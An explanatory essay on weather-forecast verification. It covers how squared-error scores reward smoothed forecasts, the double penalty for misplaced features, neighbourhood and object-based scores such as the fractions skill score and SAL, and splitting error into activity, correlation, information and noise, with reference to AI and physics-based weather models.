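In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to isolate the effect of which summary of the possible outcomes a model reports. (AIWP stands for artificial intelligence based weather prediction, and NWP for numerical weather prediction, here meaning physics-based models.) A "weather state" W takes a random value between 0 and 10. The outcome Y comes from a skewed distribution that shifts upwards and widens as W increases. Four imaginary models are given the exact value of W but report different numbers: W itself, the mean of Y given W, the median, and the 90% quantile, which Y has a 90% chance of falling below.

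When W is 4, for example, the models report 4, 8, 6.7 and 15.6. Anyone who knows one of these numbers can work out the other three, so no model has any advantage in knowledge. Their scores over 10,000 outcomes were as follows:

| Reported value | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 |
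| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** |

A different forecast does best on each score, as the theory predicts. The RMSE of the quantile forecast is 64% higher than that of the mean, a much larger gap than is usual between competing weather models. Reporting the median instead of the mean raises the RMSE by only 2%, but the conclusions of published comparisons sometimes depend on differences of that size. Gneiting and colleagues also calculated a probabilistic measure, potential CRPS, which is the same for all four forecasts.

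The simulation shows that forecasts based on the same information can have very different RMSEs. It doesn't show how much of the difference between real models comes from their choice of target, because real models also differ in what they can predict. ECMWF's forecasters would expect the problem to be smaller for temperature and pressure, whose distributions are fairly symmetric, so the mean and median are nearly equal. For wind speed and precipitation, ECMWF suggests that the median may be more useful, although forecasting it will give a higher RMSE.

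### Is smoothing a fault?

The case against smoothing rests on three premises:

1. A forecast should describe a state that the atmosphere could be in, and an average of possible states usually is not one.
2. Calculations that start from the average give wrong answers.
3. Smoothing adds no knowledge of the coming weather.

If all three are true, lowering RMSE by smoothing a forecast does not improve it, and a score that rewards smoothing can rank a worse forecast above a better one.

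There is good evidence that averages are unrealistic. ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting* notes that the average cloud in an ensemble mean may not match the average rain, and that the weakened pressure gradients can mislead a forecaster who uses them to estimate the wind. Data-driven models can have the same weakness without any explicit averaging. In forecasts started on 22 August 2020, shortly before Hurricane Laura struck the United States, Kochkov and colleagues found that the machine-learning models produced much blurrier humidity maps than HRES did. They conclude that blurry forecasts are physically inconsistent and misrepresent extreme weather.

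Defenders of smoothing reply that realistic detail can be just as misleading. Anders Persson, who wrote the original version of the user guide, told ECMWF in an interview that a ten-day pressure forecast looks as realistic as an analysed map, but most of its details are usually misleading. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* gives an example from October 2022. A forecast six and a half days ahead showed gales over southern and northwest France, but the next two runs, 12 and 24 hours later, showed a weaker circulation. A forecaster could have justified predicting only windy, unsettled weather. Models currently forecast fronts well to about day two and large lows to about day four, so the position of a sharp front on a day-six map is mostly a guess.

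Whether a forecast needs to be realistic depends on how much of the map someone uses. A flood model needs rainfall, temperature and wind values that could occur together. Someone who wants only tomorrow's temperature in one city doesn't need that consistency, and the average is often a temperature that could occur.

Calculations based on the average go wrong when the quantity of interest is not proportional to the forecast variable. For example, the power available in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. If the wind is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s, the mean is 10 m/s and its cube is 1000. But the cubes of the two possible speeds are 125 and 3375, which average 1750, so using the mean speed underestimates the expected power by 43%. Averaging wind vectors causes a similar error. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the two vectors average to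 zero, which implies no wind.

A single realistic forecast avoids the bias in wind power, but it has a higher error on any particular day:

| Method | Average forecast of the cube | RMSE of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of one possible wind speed | 1750 | 2298 |
| Cube of the mean wind speed | 1000 | 1790 |
| Mean of the possible cubes | 1750 | 1625 |

Realistic forecasts are much better than the mean wind for estimating a wind farm's output over a whole year, because their errors cancel out while the bias from using the mean wind remains. For each day's output, the mean wind has the lower RMSE despite its bias. The best method for both is to calculate the power for each possible wind and then average the results. This requires an ensemble or some other estimate of the probabilities, which a single deterministic forecast, smooth or sharp, does not provide.

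The sharp forecast can have a clearer advantage when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose each of the two towns has a bridge that must close in winds above 25 m/s. Closing a bridge costs 1 unit, and leaving it open in the storm costs 10. A forecast of 15 m/s at both towns has the lowest RMSE but leads to the largest loss, 10, because both bridges stay open. If the forecaster names one town instead, that town closes its bridge, but the storm hits the other town half the time, so the expected loss is 6. If the towns know that each has a 50% chance of the storm, they close both bridges at a cost of 2.

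Smoothing a forecast by simple damping adds no knowledge. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, class smoothing, like bias correction, as calibration, which a centre can carry out after the model has run. They argue that calibration cannot improve a system's basic ability to distinguish one outcome from another. In their analysis, the ensemble mean outperforms the control run because it has less noise, and it contains no additional information about the observed anomaly.

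However, the ensemble mean does more than scale down a single forecast. Bonavita and Geer report that its day-ten anomaly correlation for Z500 in the northern hemisphere was above 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for the control. Multiplying all the control's anomalies by the same factor would not have changed its correlation. The ensemble mean keeps features the members share and weakens those on which they differ, so it adds no detail but gives useful information about which features to trust. As ECMWF points out, a small feature near Portugal may be less predictable than one of the same size over Finland, and a fixed blurring filter would smooth both equally.

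The strongest argument for the mean is that some users have a quadratic loss, meaning that doubling the error quadruples their loss. For them, the conditional mean is the optimal forecast. Many smooth loss functions are approximately quadratic when errors are small, so the mean is a sensible default at short lead times. It is much harder to defend when the possibilities are as different as a storm and a calm day. Averaging also makes forecasts steadier. ECMWF found that, in percentage terms, it reduces the jumps between successive forecasts about three times as much as it reduces the error.

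ECMWF resolves the dispute for its own forecasts by distinguishing smoothing within the model from smoothing by forecasters. Developers want a model to contain weather at all scales, whether or not it is predictable, so a model that loses variability during its run is faulty even if its RMSE falls. Forecasters, however, should remove unpredictable features before issuing a single-valued forecast, and if this lowers the error, the public gets a better forecast. In its current guidance, ECMWF still tells forecasters to produce "forecasts with fewer details" than the model output. The distinction makes practical sense because a centre can smooth a realistic run afterwards but can't recover features the model has lost.

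Data-driven models don't fit this division well. A physics-based centre usually calibrates its output in a separate step, whereas Bonavita and Geer observe that developers of machine-learning models build calibration into the model by training it to minimise total error. The smoothing then serves the purpose of post-processing, which is acceptable under ECMWF's rule, but it happens during the run, where the same rule classes it as a fault. This is convenient for someone who only needs a low expected error, but a developer who wants to know whether the model predicts the atmosphere better than HRES has to work out how much of its lower RMSE comes from smoothing.

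## The double penalty for misplaced weather features

When a forecast puts a storm of the right size and strength in the wrong place, the misplacement adds to the squared error twice, once where the storm occurred but was not forecast and again where it was forecast but did not occur. A forecast with no storm makes only the first error. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it is how the advantage of the conditional mean appears on a single weather map.

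Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, calculate how accurately a forecast has to position rain. Suppose rain with an intensity of 1 covers half of a region. A sharp forecast has the right intensity and area, and overlaps a fraction f of the observed rain. Its MSE is 1 − f. A dry forecast has an MSE of 0.5, and a uniform forecast of half the intensity everywhere has an MSE of 0.25. The sharp forecast must overlap more than half of the observed rain to beat the dry forecast, and more than three quarters to beat the uniform one.

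### Displacement, amplitude and residual error

Later papers usually trace the double penalty to *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman, 1995). *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the effect, as do Bonavita and Geer. The difficulty was already familiar by 1995, since Bougeault points to a 1983 paper by Anthes as an early discussion of how to verify high-resolution models.

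Hoffman measured how much of a forecast's error comes from misplacement by splitting the error into three parts. Displacement error is the part that disappears when the forecast is moved to fit the analysis as well as possible. Amplitude error is the part that disappears when the moved forecast is then strengthened or weakened. The rest is residual error. The movement has to be smooth and large in scale, because otherwise the method could shuffle individual values around the map until they fitted. In a 48-hour forecast of Z500 for the northern hemisphere, displacement and amplitude errors together accounted for most of the total error, and displacement error was the larger of the two.

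*Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis* (Hoffman, 1998) describes a later version of the method. Starting with the unmoved forecast, a computer shifts the values along a smooth field of arrows, adds a smooth correction, and calculates the squared difference from the analysis. It then adjusts the arrows and the correction to reduce that difference, and repeats the process 100 times. The table gives the share of the squared error that this removed from a NASA model forecast starting on 11 March 1993. Potential vorticity, which combines the air's rotation with its vertical layering, has much more fine detail than the other two variables.

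| Lead time | Sea-level pressure | Z500 | Potential vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 74% | 83% | 41% |
| 60 hours | 88% | 91% | 68% |
| 120 hours | 95% | 95% | 76% |

These shares overstate the importance of displacement. They include the added correction, and the fit has a few hundred adjustable numbers, so it could probably remove much of almost any large-scale error. The forecast also covered an exceptional storm on the US East Coast. At 60 hours, the model placed the storm's centre too far west-northwest and made it about 30 hPa too shallow. Du (2000) applied the same split to an ensemble forecast of rainfall and found that displacement and amplitude together made up most of that error too.

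### The cost of a displaced wave

A simple wave shows exactly when a misplaced feature scores worse than no feature. Let the real field be A cos x, where A is the amplitude and x runs through 360° over one wavelength. The forecast has the same wave displaced by an angle d, so it is A cos(x − d). Averaged over a wavelength, the squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{A^2}{2}+\frac{A^2}{2}-A^2\cos d=A^2(1-\cos d)$$

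The first term is the average square of the real wave, the second is that of the forecast wave, and the third reduces the error according to how well the two match. A forecast with no wave has only the first term, so its MSE is A²/2. The two forecasts have equal error when cos d is ½, at a displacement of 60°, or one sixth of a wavelength. At larger displacements, the forecast with no wave has the lower error.

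| Displacement | MSE of the displaced wave | Compared with no wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of a wavelength | 0.13 A² | 0.27 times |
| 1/6 | 0.50 A² | Equal |
| 1/4 | 1.00 A² | 2 times |
| 1/2 | 2.00 A² | 4 times |

The penalty is exactly double when the forecast wave is displaced by a quarter of a wavelength, where the two waves are uncorrelated. The penalty grows with further displacement because forecast crests start to fall on observed troughs. An isolated storm has no trough beside it, so its penalty stays at double no matter how far away it is forecast.

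A model can usually forecast a weaker wave instead of a full one or none. Suppose it places a wave one sixth of a wavelength too far east half the time and equally far west the other half. The full wave and no wave both have an MSE of 0.5 A², but a wave of half the amplitude has an MSE of only 0.375 A². Weakening a feature whose position is uncertain therefore lowers the error, and it makes the forecast map look blurred.

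Real weather mixes scales, so Goeber and Wilson also tested a long wave with a short pulse on top, like a front within a larger weather system. Once the displacement exceeded about a fifth of the short wavelength, a forecast without the pulse had a lower RMSE than one with it. They write that RMSE penalizes the detailed model "rather unjustly" if the front is misplaced only because the whole weather system is. But a finer model may also place the large systems better, which would reduce the penalty.

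### Why small features suffer most

A given displacement in kilometres is a larger fraction of a short wave than of a long one. Meteorologists describe the scale of a wave by its wavenumber, the number of complete waves that fit around the globe. The table shows the effect of a 50 km displacement.

| Wavenumber | Wavelength | MSE from a 50 km displacement | Displacement beyond which no wave scores better |
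|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 km | 0.0008 A² | 1,330 km |
| 20 | 2,000 km | 0.012 A² | 330 km |
| 80 | 500 km | 0.19 A² | 83 km |
| 200 | 200 km | 1.00 A² | 33 km |

For equal amplitudes, a 50 km displacement adds about 1,300 times as much mean squared error at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 1,600 because it replaces 1 − cos d, where d is the phase shift, with d²/2. That approximation works only for small angles, and 50 km is already a quarter of a wavelength at wavenumber 200. The paper also says that leaving a feature out becomes the better strategy when its position is uncertain by about half a wavelength, but the exact formula puts the threshold at a sixth. The paper gives the mean squared error from omission as A², twice the correct value, but even that would raise the threshold only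 to a quarter of a wavelength.

Short waves in the atmosphere usually have much smaller amplitudes than long ones, so they contribute far less to a global RMSE than one might expect from the ratio of 1,300. For Z500 their contribution is tiny. But the last column of the table does not depend on amplitude, so a model that misplaces a 200 km wave by more than 33 km would have a lower RMSE without the wave, however weak it is.

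### Finer grids and blurred forecasts

The double penalty was a practical problem for weather centres long before machine learning. A finer grid lets a model produce sharper fronts and heavier showers, which gives it more features to misplace.

In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001) tested this over western Washington State by running the same regional model with grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km and comparing the forecasts with station observations over two years. Temperature and wind forecasts improved substantially between 36 and 12 km but only slightly between 12 and 4 km. Sea-level pressure forecasts hardly improved. Rainfall scores generally got worse at 4 km, although forecasts of heavy rain on windward slopes seemed to get better.

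Earlier studies based on forecasters' judgement had found that grids of 10 km or less generally produced more realistic forecasts. The group's full 2002 paper reached a similar conclusion about realism but warned that measured accuracy did not necessarily improve by much. In one of its cases, the 4 km forecast had the more realistic structure and strength, but the usual scores did not reflect this because of a small timing error.

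The double penalty explains only some of these results. The 4 km rainfall scores were worse largely because the model produced too much rain over windward slopes and mountain crests, a bias that almost any score would penalize. Mass and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only periods when the model had forecast the large-scale weather well. If misplaced weather systems had been hurting the 4 km forecasts in particular, those forecasts should have improved the most, but all three resolutions improved about equally. Errors in the position of small features could still have hurt the finest grid, since good large-scale forecasts do not remove them.

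Blurring a forecast on purpose is a more direct test because nothing else changes. In *A Machine Learning Outlook*, Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023) applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, to forecasts from the US Global Forecast System, a physics-based model. One case was a five-day forecast of Storm Darcy, which brought heavy snow and high winds to northwest Europe in February 2021. Blurring lowered the RMSE for precipitable water, the total water vapour in a column of air, by 0.1 kg/m².

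They also trained a neural network to correct the same model's forecasts. They then compared the three maps using a measure of blurriness that is close to zero when a forecast is as sharp as the analysis.

| Forecast of Storm Darcy | Change in RMSE (kg/m²) | Blurriness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.03 |
| Blurred | −0.10 | 0.88 |
| Corrected by the network | −0.28 | 0.58 |

The network's map was less blurry than the deliberately blurred one, yet its error fell almost three times as far, so blurring alone can't account for the network's improvement, though it probably contributed. This comparison covers only one storm and one variable. Water vapour has a lot of fine detail, so blurring would probably help less for Z500.

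### The fractions skill score

One remedy is to stop requiring an exact match at each grid point. A simple way to do this is to average both the forecast and the observations over larger areas before comparing them. Ebert calls this upscaling in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*. A forecast then scores well if it has the right average over each area, even if it predicts widespread drizzle instead of one violent shower.

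Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, instead compare how much of each area has rain above some threshold. Their fractions skill score (FSS) takes four steps:

1. Put the forecast and the radar observations on the same grid. Mark a square 1 if its rainfall reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
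2. Around each square, draw a neighbourhood n squares wide and n squares high, and calculate the fraction of its squares marked 1. Do this for the observations, giving O, and for the forecast, giving M.
3. Compare the two sets of fractions, adding over all the squares on the grid:

$$\mathrm{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum(O-M)^2}{\sum O^2+\sum M^2}$$

4. Repeat with larger neighbourhoods to see how the score changes with scale.

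The denominator is the largest value the numerator can have, which occurs when the forecast and observed fractions never overlap. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

A small example, adapted from one by Goeber and Wilson, shows the effect. On a six-by-six grid, 4 mm of rain falls in row 3, column 3, and the other squares stay dry. A sharp forecast puts the 4 mm one square too far east. A smeared forecast puts 1 mm in the correct square and 1 mm in each of its neighbours to the east, south and southeast. Both forecasts have the correct total of 4 mm.

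With three-by-three neighbourhoods, the observed fraction is 1/9 in nine squares, and the sharp forecast's fraction is also 1/9 in nine squares. Six squares belong to both groups. The other six, three from each group, each add 1/81 to the numerator. The denominator is 18/81, so the FSS is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. The same method gives the remaining scores.

| Score | Sharp forecast | Smeared forecast |
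|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.94 mm | 0.58 mm |
| FSS at 1 mm, single squares | 0 | 0.40 |
| FSS at 1 mm, 3 × 3 squares | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| FSS at 1 mm, 5 × 5 squares | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| FSS at 4 mm, single squares | 0 | 0 |
| FSS at 4 mm, 3 × 3 squares | 0.67 | 0 |
| FSS at 4 mm, 5 × 5 squares | 0.80 | 0 |

The smeared forecast has a lower RMSE than the sharp one and, for light rain on single squares, a higher FSS. Counting hits and misses above a threshold, as WMO requires for rainfall, therefore doesn't avoid the double penalty. The sharp forecast has the higher FSS once the neighbourhood is wider than its position error. With a 4 mm threshold, the smeared forecast scores zero at every scale because it has no heavy rain anywhere.

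Goeber and Wilson think a model developer would probably prefer the sharp forecast, because the model that made it can produce heavy rain and may put it in the right place next time.

Roberts and Lean tested the FSS with a narrow band of rain displaced by various distances. The score stayed at zero until the neighbourhood was wider than the displacement, and reached about one half when it was twice as wide. They treated the smallest scale at which the score reaches one half, or slightly more where rain is common, as the smallest scale at which a forecast is useful.

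They then used the score on 40 forecasts from ten days of summer showers and thunderstorms over southern England, with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km. For the wettest 5% of the area, the 1 km model became useful at a scale of 65 km and the 12 km model at 84 km. When they compared single 5 km squares, all the models did badly and differed little. Matching point by point would have mostly hidden the finer grid's advantage. That advantage did not hold every day. On 27 April 2004, all the models put the rain in the wrong place, and the 12 km forecast scored better than the finer ones.

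### What the fractions skill score overlooks

The FSS doesn't measure how the rain is arranged within a neighbourhood. In an illustration by Roberts and Lean, the forecast is wrong at the central square, but the forecast and the observations each have rain in 6 of the 25 squares in the neighbourhood, so the two fractions are equal. Six scattered showers and one solid band would give the same fraction there. It also doesn't measure how far the rain exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 4 mm, a forecast of 5 mm scores the same as one of 50 mm.

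Roberts and Lean often replaced the fixed threshold with a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of squares in each map. This isolates errors in position but hides errors in amount. The 12 km model produced far too little heavy rain, and with a threshold of 16 mm its FSS was only 0.05 even at scales above 100 km. With percentile thresholds it did about as well as the 4 km model. A smooth forecast could likewise get a good percentile score by putting its weak maxima in the right places.

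The usual standard for a useful score is also unreliable. In an example from East Africa on 15 March 2019, described in *How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2025), the forecast passed the standard with neighbourhoods about 2,500 km wide, although at that scale it had more rain where the observations had less. This can happen because the fractions in very large neighbourhoods are all close to the regional average, so they differ little even when the pattern is reversed. Antonio and Aitchison instead compare the forecast with one that scatters the same amount of rain at random. By that test, the East African forecast had skill only in neighbourhoods less than about 200 km wide.

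### Object-based scores

Another remedy is to treat each area of rain as an object and compare its properties. Roberts and Lean note that this can show how well a model represents particular kinds of weather. They add that methods which pair forecast objects with observed ones need a forecast good enough to make the pairs clear. If a model predicts three storms and two occur elsewhere, there may be no sensible way to pair them.

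SAL, short for structure, amplitude and location, avoids the pairing. It first identifies each connected area where rainfall exceeds a threshold, often one fifteenth of the highest value on the map. It then gives three numbers, all zero for a perfect forecast.

Amplitude compares the average rainfall over the whole region, D, in the forecast and the observations:

$$A=\frac{D_f-D_o}{\tfrac12(D_f+D_o)}$$

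Amplitude runs from −2 to +2, and a positive value means too much rain. Structure uses the same formula, but replaces D with the total rainfall of an object divided by its peak, averaged over the objects with more weight for the wetter ones. This ratio is large for broad, flat areas of rain and small for narrow, intense ones. Location is the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the centres of mass of the forecast and observed rain, divided by the greatest distance across the region. The second compares how widely the forecast and observed objects are spread around those centres.

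In the six-by-six example, both forecasts have the right total, so their amplitude errors are zero. The sharp forecast also has a structure error of zero, and its location error is 0.12. The smeared forecast has a slightly smaller location error, 0.08, because its centre is closer to the observed rain. But the ratio of its total to its peak is 4 instead of 1, which gives a structure error of 3/2.5, or +1.2. SAL therefore measures the smoothing that lowered the RMSE separately from the error in position.

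The location term can miss serious errors, however. Suppose two equal showers fall in the northeast and southwest corners of a square region, and the forecast puts them in the northwest and southeast. The centre of mass, the spread, the total rainfall and the shape of the showers are all correct, so SAL gives the forecast a perfect result. The scores also depend on the size of the region and on the threshold that defines an object. SAL produces three scores, so ranking two models requires deciding how much a structure error matters compared with a location error.

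The FSS and SAL work best for rainfall, which has clear edges and large dry areas. A Z500 map has a value everywhere and no obvious boundaries between features, so any threshold that divides it into objects is largely arbitrary.

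## Separating forecast amplitude from forecast correlation

A Z500 map has no distinct objects to match, so meteorologists check for smoothing with two numbers they can calculate for any field. One is forecast activity, the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies, which measures how strong the anomalies are. The other is the anomaly correlation (ACC). These two numbers, the activity of the real atmosphere and the bias together determine the MSE.

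### The formula for MSE

Subtract the average forecast anomaly over the region from each forecast anomaly, do the same for the observed anomalies, and call the results f′ and o′. Both use the same climatology, so it cancels in f′ − o′, which is the forecast error without its bias. Squaring this difference and averaging over the region gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}=A_f^2+A_o^2-2A_fA_o\,r$$

where A_f is the forecast activity, A_o is the observed activity and r is the ACC. The last term comes from the average of f′ times o′, which equals A_f A_o r by the definition of a correlation. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, broke down the skill of anomaly forecasts in an equivalent way.

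In the four-point temperature example, the forecast activity is 3.30 °C, the observed activity is 2.69 °C and the ACC is 0.80. The ACC was 0.77 without the area weights and without subtracting the averages. The formula gives 10.89 + 7.22 − 14.22 = 3.89 °C², which is the full MSE of 4 °C² minus the 0.11 °C² due to bias.

Rearranging the formula shows which forecast activity gives the lowest error:

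$$\mathrm{MSE}=(A_f-rA_o)^2+(1-r^2)A_o^2$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast activity, and it is zero when A_f equals r times A_o, the same condition as in Murphy's skill formula. In the four-point example, multiplying the forecast anomalies by 0.65 lowers the bias-free MSE from 3.89 to its minimum of 2.58 °C².

The next table shows the effect of damping, which means multiplying all the anomalies by the same number below 1. The ACC is 0.6 throughout and the observed activity is 1.

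| Forecast activity | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0 (climatology) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Damping the forecast from an activity of 1 to 0.6 cuts the MSE from 0.80 to 0.64 and the RMSE by 11%. A forecast damped to an activity of 0.2 has the same RMSE as one with a realistic activity of 1, so RMSE alone can't distinguish them.

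The possible gain depends strongly on the correlation r. For a forecast with realistic activity, the best damping multiplies the RMSE by √((1 + r)/2), which reduces it by 2.5% at an ACC of 0.9, 5% at 0.8 and 16% at 0.4. The ACC of ECMWF's control forecast for Z500 falls to about 0.6 only around day ten. Uniform damping could therefore explain only a small part of a 10% difference in RMSE at day three, but all of it at day ten.

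Murphy and Epstein interpret the square of the ACC as potential skill, the skill a forecast would have with no bias and ideal damping. They compared it with the actual skill in a small sample of geopotential forecasts from the US medium-range forecast model, at lead times of one to ten days. After about four days, the actual skill was considerably lower than the potential skill. Murphy and Epstein describe the difference as a penalty for keeping unpredictable features in the forecast.

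### Smoothing that raises the correlation

Damping all anomalies by the same factor preserves their pattern, so the ACC does not change. Real smoothing usually weakens small features more than large ones, which changes the pattern and can raise the ACC.

Suppose that large weather systems account for 80% of the variance in both the forecast and the real atmosphere, and small features account for the other 20%. The forecast's correlation with reality is 0.75 for the large systems and zero for the small features, so the overall ACC is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. Removing the small features from the forecast keeps the part that correlates with reality but lowers the forecast's activity to √0.8, or 0.89, of its original value. The ACC therefore rises to 0.60/0.89, or 0.67.

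| Forecast | Activity | ACC | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All features damped equally | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Small features removed | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Small features removed, the rest damped | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Removing the small features lowers the error more than the best uniform damping does, and reduces activity much less. A modest drop in activity can therefore accompany a large reduction in RMSE.

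Smoothing can raise the ACC even when it removes useful information. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 at small scales and 0.675 at large scales, which again gives an overall ACC of 0.60. Removing the small-scale features still raises the ACC very slightly, although the forecast had some skill at those scales.

Averaging an ensemble is a more effective kind of selective smoothing. In a perfect ensemble where 60% of the weather's variance is predictable, a single member and the real weather have only the predictable part in common, so the member's ACC is 0.60. The mean of a very large ensemble contains only the predictable part. Its activity is √0.6, or about 0.77, its ACC is also 0.77, and its MSE is 0.40, half that of the member. These correlations are close to those of ECMWF's control forecast and ensemble mean for Z500 at day ten.

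No forecast based on the same information can be expected to have a higher correlation than the conditional mean. After ideal damping, any forecast has an MSE of (1 − r²)A_o², so a forecast with a higher correlation would also have a lower MSE than the conditional mean, which is impossible. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) likewise describes the ACC as insensitive to systematic bias but inherently connected to squared error. A high ACC can therefore rule out uniform damping as the source of a model's low RMSE, but not other kinds of smoothing.

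### ECMWF's plot of accuracy against activity

Published comparisons express forecast activity relative to the real atmosphere in two ways. *Deep Learning Weather Models for Subregional Ocean Forecasting* (2025) divides the forecast activity by the observed activity, so 1 is realistic. Pereira and colleagues subtract the observed activity from the forecast activity and divide the result by the observed activity, so 0 is realistic and negative values indicate smoothing. If the forecast activity is 2.7 °C and the observed activity is 3.0 °C, the first method gives 0.9 and the second gives −10%.

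*Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) plots forecast activity against accuracy for Z500 in the northern extratropics. Each model's curve runs from day 1 to day 10. One axis shows how far the forecast's activity is above or below that of the IFS analysis, and the other shows how far its ACC is above or below that of the IFS control. An ideal model would stay near zero on the activity axis and score as high as possible on the accuracy axis.

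All the data-driven models had less activity than the analysis but tended to have a higher ACC than the control, especially at longer lead times. AIFS gained substantially in accuracy, and its activity did not drift during the forecast. Microsoft's Aurora, which ECMWF had just added to its public charts, was similar to most of the others.

FuXi was the exception, as its accuracy rose sharply and its activity fell sharply after day 5, making it resemble the IFS ensemble mean. The change is probably related to FuXi's switch to a second network at day 5. ECMWF removed FuXi from its charts because it saw limited value in giving users something like the ensemble mean. That makes sense for ECMWF, which already has an ensemble mean, but a weather service that can't afford to run an ensemble might find a single model with similar properties useful.

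Because the plot measures accuracy with ACC, uniform damping would move a model along the activity axis only. FuXi's gain in accuracy must therefore have come from selective smoothing, better prediction or both. If the plot used RMSE, damping alone could move a model along both axes. Seegebrecht et al. (2026), in *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts*, ask how much the apparent trade-off between accuracy and activity depends on the measures used, and whether it differs between data-driven and physics-based models.

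### Information error and noise error

The formula for MSE also has a geometric form. The observed and forecast anomaly maps can be represented as arrows of lengths A_o and A_f, both starting from a point that represents climatology. The cosine of the angle between them is the ACC, so an ACC of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53°. The distance between their tips is the RMSE with the bias removed. Damping shortens the forecast arrow, and the distance is smallest when the line between the tips meets the forecast arrow at a right angle.

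Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble forecasting*, split the forecast arrow into a part along the observed arrow, which they call Information, and a part at right angles to it, which they call Noise. They square both parts and divide them by the square of the observed arrow's length. Bonavita and Geer kept the split but applied it to the error:

$$\mathrm{IE}=|A_o-rA_f|,\qquad \mathrm{NE}=A_f\sqrt{1-r^2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\mathrm{IE}^2+\mathrm{NE}^2$$

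The information error (IE) is the part of the observed anomaly that the forecast misses. The noise error (NE) is the part of the forecast that is unrelated to the observed anomaly.

Bonavita and Geer preferred errors because the forecast's component along the observed anomaly can be larger than the anomaly itself if the forecast is too active. In their example, four forecasts contain 0.99, 1.01, 0.98 and 1.02 times the observed anomaly. These values average exactly 1 even though none of the forecasts is perfect, whereas their information errors average 0.015.

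With an ACC of 0.6, damping the forecast's activity from 1 to 0.6 lowers the noise error from 0.80 to 0.48 but raises the information error from 0.40 to 0.64. Removing only the unpredictable small features instead lowers the noise error to 0.66 and leaves the information error at 0.40. Bonavita and Geer therefore advise developers to accept a lower RMSE as an improvement only if the information error has not risen.

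ECMWF calculates these quantities for each forecast and then averages them over many dates. The formula is exact for a single forecast but only approximate for the averages, although Bonavita and Geer found it reasonably close for Z500.

Activity, ACC and information error also depend on the choice of climatology, but RMSE doesn't. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) applies the split using a climatology from only four years, 2017 to 2020, whereas WeatherBench 2 uses thirty. Any error in the climatology appears in both the forecast and the observed anomalies and makes them look more alike. If the true ACC is 0.6 and the climatology's error variance is a quarter of the anomaly variance, the calculated ACC is 0.85/1.25, or 0.68.

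### Two changes to the IFS

Bonavita and Geer tested the split on two proposed changes to the IFS. The first reduced the vertical mixing of air in the stratosphere. The model used formulas at every height that were derived from observations near the ground, and this made wind and temperature change too gradually with height at the bottom of the stratosphere. In a test over the winter of 2020–21, the reduced mixing improved the RMSE of winds at these heights outside the tropics in some cases and worsened it in others. Where the RMSE rose, the increase came entirely from noise error, and most of the deterioration disappeared in the information error. Forecast activity also rose to a more realistic level.

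The second change adjusted how the model steps forward in time to suppress false waves in the stratosphere. In a test over the winter of 2021–22, both RMSE and ACC improved significantly there, but activity fell. Noise error decreased, while information error increased in areas such as the southern stratosphere. Bonavita and Geer conclude that these losses need further investigation, although the change also helped the model fit new observations of the stratosphere.

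These results are less clear than they appear, because changing the amplitude alone also changes the information error. For a forecast with realistic activity and an ACC of 0.9, damping by 2% raises the information error from 0.100 to 0.118, an 18% increase, while lowering the RMSE by 0.9%. In both IFS tests, the information error moved in the direction that the change in activity alone would produce. The improvement in ACC from the second change is better evidence that the model improved, since uniform damping can't raise the ACC, though selective smoothing can.

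The split is easier to interpret when activity stays the same. Bonavita and Geer tested adding data from the Advanced Technology Microwave Sounder, a satellite instrument, and found that both kinds of error fell while activity hardly changed. They caution that new observations also change the analysis used as the truth, so a check against independent observations would be better.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions with hindsight so that its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. Over 732 forecasts, this cut a weighted MSE at day ten by an average of 86%. Because the adjustments minimised squared error, smoothing might have contributed, so they separated amplitude from correlation in a further 61 forecasts. Information error fell substantially for all four variables checked, including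 Z500 and 2 m temperature, while activity stayed close to that of ERA5 for most of them.

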